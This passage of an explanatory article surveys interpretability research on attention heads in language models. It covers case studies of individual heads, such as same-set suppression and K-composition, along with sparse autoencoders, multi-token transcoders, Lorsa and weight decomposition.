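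The PCA evidence isn't proof, because the directions that PCA picks out may have little effect on the attention score. Two behaviours could also differ only along a direction that PCA leaves out. A stricter test would be to build three new heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original head. Luger and colleagues propose this test but have not carried it out.

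Even a behaviour that looks simple can have limits that none of these views reveals. For the years, the feature analysis paired "the current token is 1" with features for particular three-digit endings, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers then put each year into the same sentence. The head attended strongly for the years 1000 to 1986, and not for the later ones. Each attribution had been correct for its own example, but a set of correct examples did not add up to a rule. (The test used one sentence, so the limit might be different in another. They give no reason for it.)

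### One cloud without clusters

Kamath and colleagues studied a head that selects the correct option in a multiple-choice question. When Luger and colleagues later looked at this head in HeadVis, none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. This is expected because such questions are a tiny part of ordinary text.

The passages gave only a vague idea of what the head does, and each PCA plot showed one continuous cloud. Such a cloud could mean that the head has a single behaviour, or that it has several that PCA can't separate.

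Feature analysis gave a more definite picture. The head's key side responds to features for content that the model has marked as relevant, and its query side responds to features that are active when the model is about to produce such content. The OV circuit then copies the marked content. The researchers found this pattern in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. But the features differ between cases. For example, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore have one behaviour, or many that share a template.

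To find out, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that land near it. This can bring together features that are almost at right angles in the residual stream. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the key matrix shrinks the first two coordinates to a tenth:

| | In the residual stream | After the key matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
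| "Correct answer" | (3, 0, 1) | (0.3, 0, 1) |
| "Sentiment label" | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 0.3, 1) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The head would respond to what the two features share and ignore most of their differences. In the real head, the nearest neighbours of "correct answer" were other features for relevant content, many unrelated to multiple choice. But for the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

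Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. "Copies relevant content when the model is about to repeat it" could describe many copying heads. The similarity of two keys also depends partly on the head's arbitrary coordinates, so the neighbours alone can't show whether the head has one behaviour.

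### The city that does not belong

The hardest of the four heads to interpret is in the middle layers, and its top tokens are mostly places, with some people and sports teams. In one passage it attends to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", which seemed the wrong way round because he is best known for playing for the Nets.

Luger and colleagues therefore wrote sentences in which one item does not belong. The head attends from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić is the one who played for Real Madrid. It attends from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe. The researchers then generated 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", with four cities from that country and one from abroad. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would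 happen about 20% of the time.

The vectors show how the head does this. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city, and subtracted the average query from the queries and the average key from the keys. The cosine similarities were:

| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Country's query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and keys of foreign cities | +0.01 |
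| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

In the residual stream, a country is slightly similar to its own cities. The head's query and key matrices turn this into a clearly negative match, so the country's own cities get low scores and the foreign city gets the most attention. The researchers call this same-set suppression. The reversal doesn't depend on the head's coordinates, which partly determine the size of the cosine between a query and a key but not its sign.

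The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's strong examples have nothing to do with places. In others, all the places come from one region, so none is the odd one out. Same-set suppression is only part of what the head does.

### How one head prepares another

One passage looked like a counterexample. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", a phrase that has nothing to do with places.

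Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambian feature at the key, the token "a". The vector at "a" therefore contained information about Zambia, which must have come from elsewhere in the text.

An earlier head's output, carried through the residual stream, can change a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition).

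The sentences about Mary and John involve two kinds of composition. According to the account that Kissane and colleagues summarise, early heads in GPT-2 mark the second "John" as a repetition. Other heads carry this mark to the end of the sentence through V-composition. There, through Q-composition, it changes the queries of the heads that copy names, so they attend less to "John".

The later head's response to the word "a" is a case of K-composition. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. The researchers ranked all the model's heads by their attention between "a" and "chikumbuso", and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes exactly the Zambian features that the later head responds to.

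Some invented numbers show how this can decide where a head attends. Suppose the earlier head gives "chikumbuso" an attention weight of 0.9 and writes the Zambian feature at strength 2 per unit of attention weight. The vector at "a" then has this feature at strength 1.8. If the query has the Ivory Coast feature at strength 2, and the later head's QK circuit gives this pair of features a weight of 1.5, the pair adds 2 × 1.8 × 1.5 = 5.4 to the score of "a", compared with 0 without the earlier head.

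To test the explanation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a":

| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
| --- | --- |
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The attention almost disappears when the name belongs with Zambia, as same-set suppression predicts. But the typical foreign country gets less than a third of the attention that Ivory Coast gets, so the mismatch with Zambia only partly explains the attention to Ivory Coast. The earlier head writes the features that the later head reads, which is evidence that it contributes, but Luger and colleagues do not report switching it off to test this.

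### Features of an attention layer's output

These cases suggest that a head is often the wrong unit to study. Researchers have tried to replace a layer's heads with more, simpler units, each with one recognisable function. Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for this. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads computes a weighted sum of value vectors, which is itself a vector of 64 numbers. The researchers joined these 12 vectors, as they are before the model applies the output matrix, into one vector of 768 numbers and trained an autoencoder to rebuild it from a few features.

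Every feature direction then consists of 12 stretches, one per head, and the length of a stretch indicates how much that head contributes:

share of head k = length of stretch k / sum of the lengths of all stretches

With two heads of two dimensions each, the direction (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) splits into (0.6, 0) for the first head and (0, 0.8) for the second. These parts have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, so the heads' shares of the total length are 43% and 57%. For fixed attention weights, the feature's strength also splits exactly into contributions from the tokens the heads read from. A feature's page can therefore highlight both the tokens where the feature is active and the tokens that made it active.

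The researchers measured how much of the layer's work the features capture by running the model with the rebuilt vectors. The autoencoders scored 76% to 99%, depending on the layer, where 0% means removing the layer's output and 100% means leaving it unchanged. On average, 3 to 21 features were active at a time. They also examined 30 random features per layer and found 80% interpretable. For one layer of the larger Gemma 2B, they found 66% interpretable, and about 90 features were active at a time.

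The features also helped explain why models have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, and the features of one were mostly about longer matches, in which at least two tokens in a row repeat. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this without the autoencoder, using random tokens that repeat. The long-match head's induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the match grew beyond one token, while the other head already scored about 0.7 with a single token. In real texts with longer matches, they replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens. The long-match head's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still scored 0.43.

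Earlier research on the Mary and John example had shown that GPT-2 uses some signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what that signal is. The features suggested that it records whether the name came before or after the word "and". The researchers tested this by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" in the original run with those from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had different names and extra filler text but the same order around "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. This is consistent with Franco and colleagues' later description of the signal as "second item in a parallel pair".

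Attention-output autoencoders do not explain why a head attends where it does, because they work on vectors that attention has already mixed. Jermyn and colleagues added features from these autoencoders to attribution graphs and found them less useful than they had hoped. The new features often resembled features already in the graphs or were easy to guess from them.

### Features with their own attention patterns

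Multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues developed, also learn how each feature moves between positions. For a single feature, the calculation is

sⱼ = strength of the feature at position j, computed from the hidden state there

pattern(i, j) = Σ over heads of loading × attention weight from i to j

output at i = (Σⱼ pattern(i, j) × sⱼ) × output direction

The loadings are fixed numbers that measure how much the feature relies on each head. Suppose a feature has a loading of 1 for one head and −0.5 for another, and these heads attend from "sleep" to "cats" with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The pattern value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the feature has strength 3 at "cats", it adds 1.5 times its output direction at "sleep". Because the feature has one strength at the source and another at the destination, its page can show where information moves from and where it moves to. An attention-output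 feature has a strength only at the destination.

The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s, or the place where a repeating pattern in computer code first breaks. Another follows negative sentiment that the text is about to reverse, and changes sign when the reversal happens. Many features combine attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one. An ordinary head can't do this by itself because attention weights are never negative. The researchers don't know what this combination is for.

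Features that rely on the same heads are often related. For example, induction features rely on known induction heads, and several of these features have almost identical loadings. Other groups of features concern the position in a clause, punctuation marks or computer code.

Multi-token transcoders take their attention weights from the original model, so they can't explain how the model computes those weights. Jermyn and colleagues remark that when a model answers a multiple-choice question, all the interesting logic is in determining where to attend.

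### Thousands of narrow heads

Before the transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues had tried to train a replacement layer with many simple heads of its own. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the results stayed messy, and the team suspected its training methods. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), the method of thousands of small heads in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, succeeds with a similar idea. A small head's value is a single number v, and its output is a multiple of one direction:

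z at position i = Σⱼ attention weight (i, j) × vⱼ

output at i = z × output direction

At each position, only the small heads with the highest z contribute. The researchers would have liked the queries and keys to be one-dimensional as well, but the results became much worse when these had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. This fits the suspicion that many attention behaviours need several directions to decide where to attend. To save memory, large groups of small heads share one query matrix and one key matrix:

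| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Small heads, approximately | 6,000 | 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Small heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer. Most of its small heads are never active, which wastes much of the computation.

In Pythia, the researchers found small heads for known behaviours, such as induction on last names, forming acronyms and counting up by one. In Llama, some small heads send a topic, such as the presidency, to all later words of a sentence. Others handle arithmetic. For "36 + 62 =", three small heads respond to the first number. One is active when the number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in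 the same way.

A language model described the small heads of Pythia and then used the descriptions to predict their activity. In 24 comparisons with attention-output autoencoders of the same size, Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. Such scores are weak evidence, though, because features from random networks can also score well.

Lorsa could help show how often a behaviour is spread over several original heads. The researchers counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each small head's output. For about half of Pythia's small heads, one was enough, and a quarter needed two. (Elsewhere the paper states that only about 25% of the small heads are spread over several, which does not match this count.) But such a spread is not necessarily superposition. For example, one small head does induction for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally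 from two original heads, each of which could be recognised as an induction head on its own.

Training also changes where the small heads attend. When the researchers kept the original query and key matrices, Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3% when it learned its own. A small head's attention pattern may therefore be one the original model never uses. They also looked for small heads that work together across layers through Q- or K-composition, as the heads did in the Zambian text, and found none in their early attempts.

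### One rule, hundreds of features

All three methods give each unit a single output direction. Luger and colleagues object that this splits behaviours that belong together.

Suppose the directions for "board", "you" and "Potter" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An induction head can write any of the three, depending on which word it attends to, but a dictionary unit always writes the same direction. If that direction is (1, 1, 1), the unit makes all three words more likely whenever it is active. The dictionary therefore needs a separate unit for each word, even though the head applies the same rule to all three, copying whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared.

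Published results show a single rule, induction, split across many features or small heads. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that mean "this word is next by induction". Their "board" feature, for example, is active in texts that contain "black board" and later another "black". Lorsa has separate small heads for induction on "you", on last names and on abbreviations. Each feature or head is easy to label, but a reader who looks at their pages one at a time may never notice that they follow the same rule.

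One could reassemble the pieces by grouping features that rely on the same heads. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with their multi-token transcoders. They expected many small groups for narrow associations and a few large ones for copying, but the group sizes formed a smooth range, however many groups they asked for. It is therefore not obvious from the data when to stop merging.

Luger and colleagues suspect that an ideal method would split the line-width head into three units but keep the answer-selection head as a single unit with many output directions. They suggest trying the existing methods on a few early heads that HeadVis has already made understandable, so that researchers could check the results.

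### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's own weights into parts instead of training a replacement layer. They train these parts so that the model needs only a few of them for any given token. Removing any combination of the others, even the most damaging one, must have little effect on the model's output. The parts must also add up to the original weights, whereas a replacement layer only has to produce similar outputs.

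The query part that directs attention to recent tokens also interacts, in most heads of its layer, with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and a few common words such as "the" and "and". This key part matters on 16% of tokens. Together, the two parts direct attention to the last boundary in the text, which may help the model close a bracket or continue a list. One head attends to boundaries many tokens back, while others attend to boundaries only a few tokens back.

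Each of these parts also reads and writes a single direction, so a broad behaviour such as copying could still be split across many parts. The researchers developed a way to group parts but rarely needed it, because most parts were interpretable on their own.

Another query part responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "becomes", but removing it usually makes a difference only when the verb follows a word like "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem". Its strongest examples alone would suggest the broader label "linking verbs", so it is worth checking where removing a unit makes a difference as well as where the unit is active.
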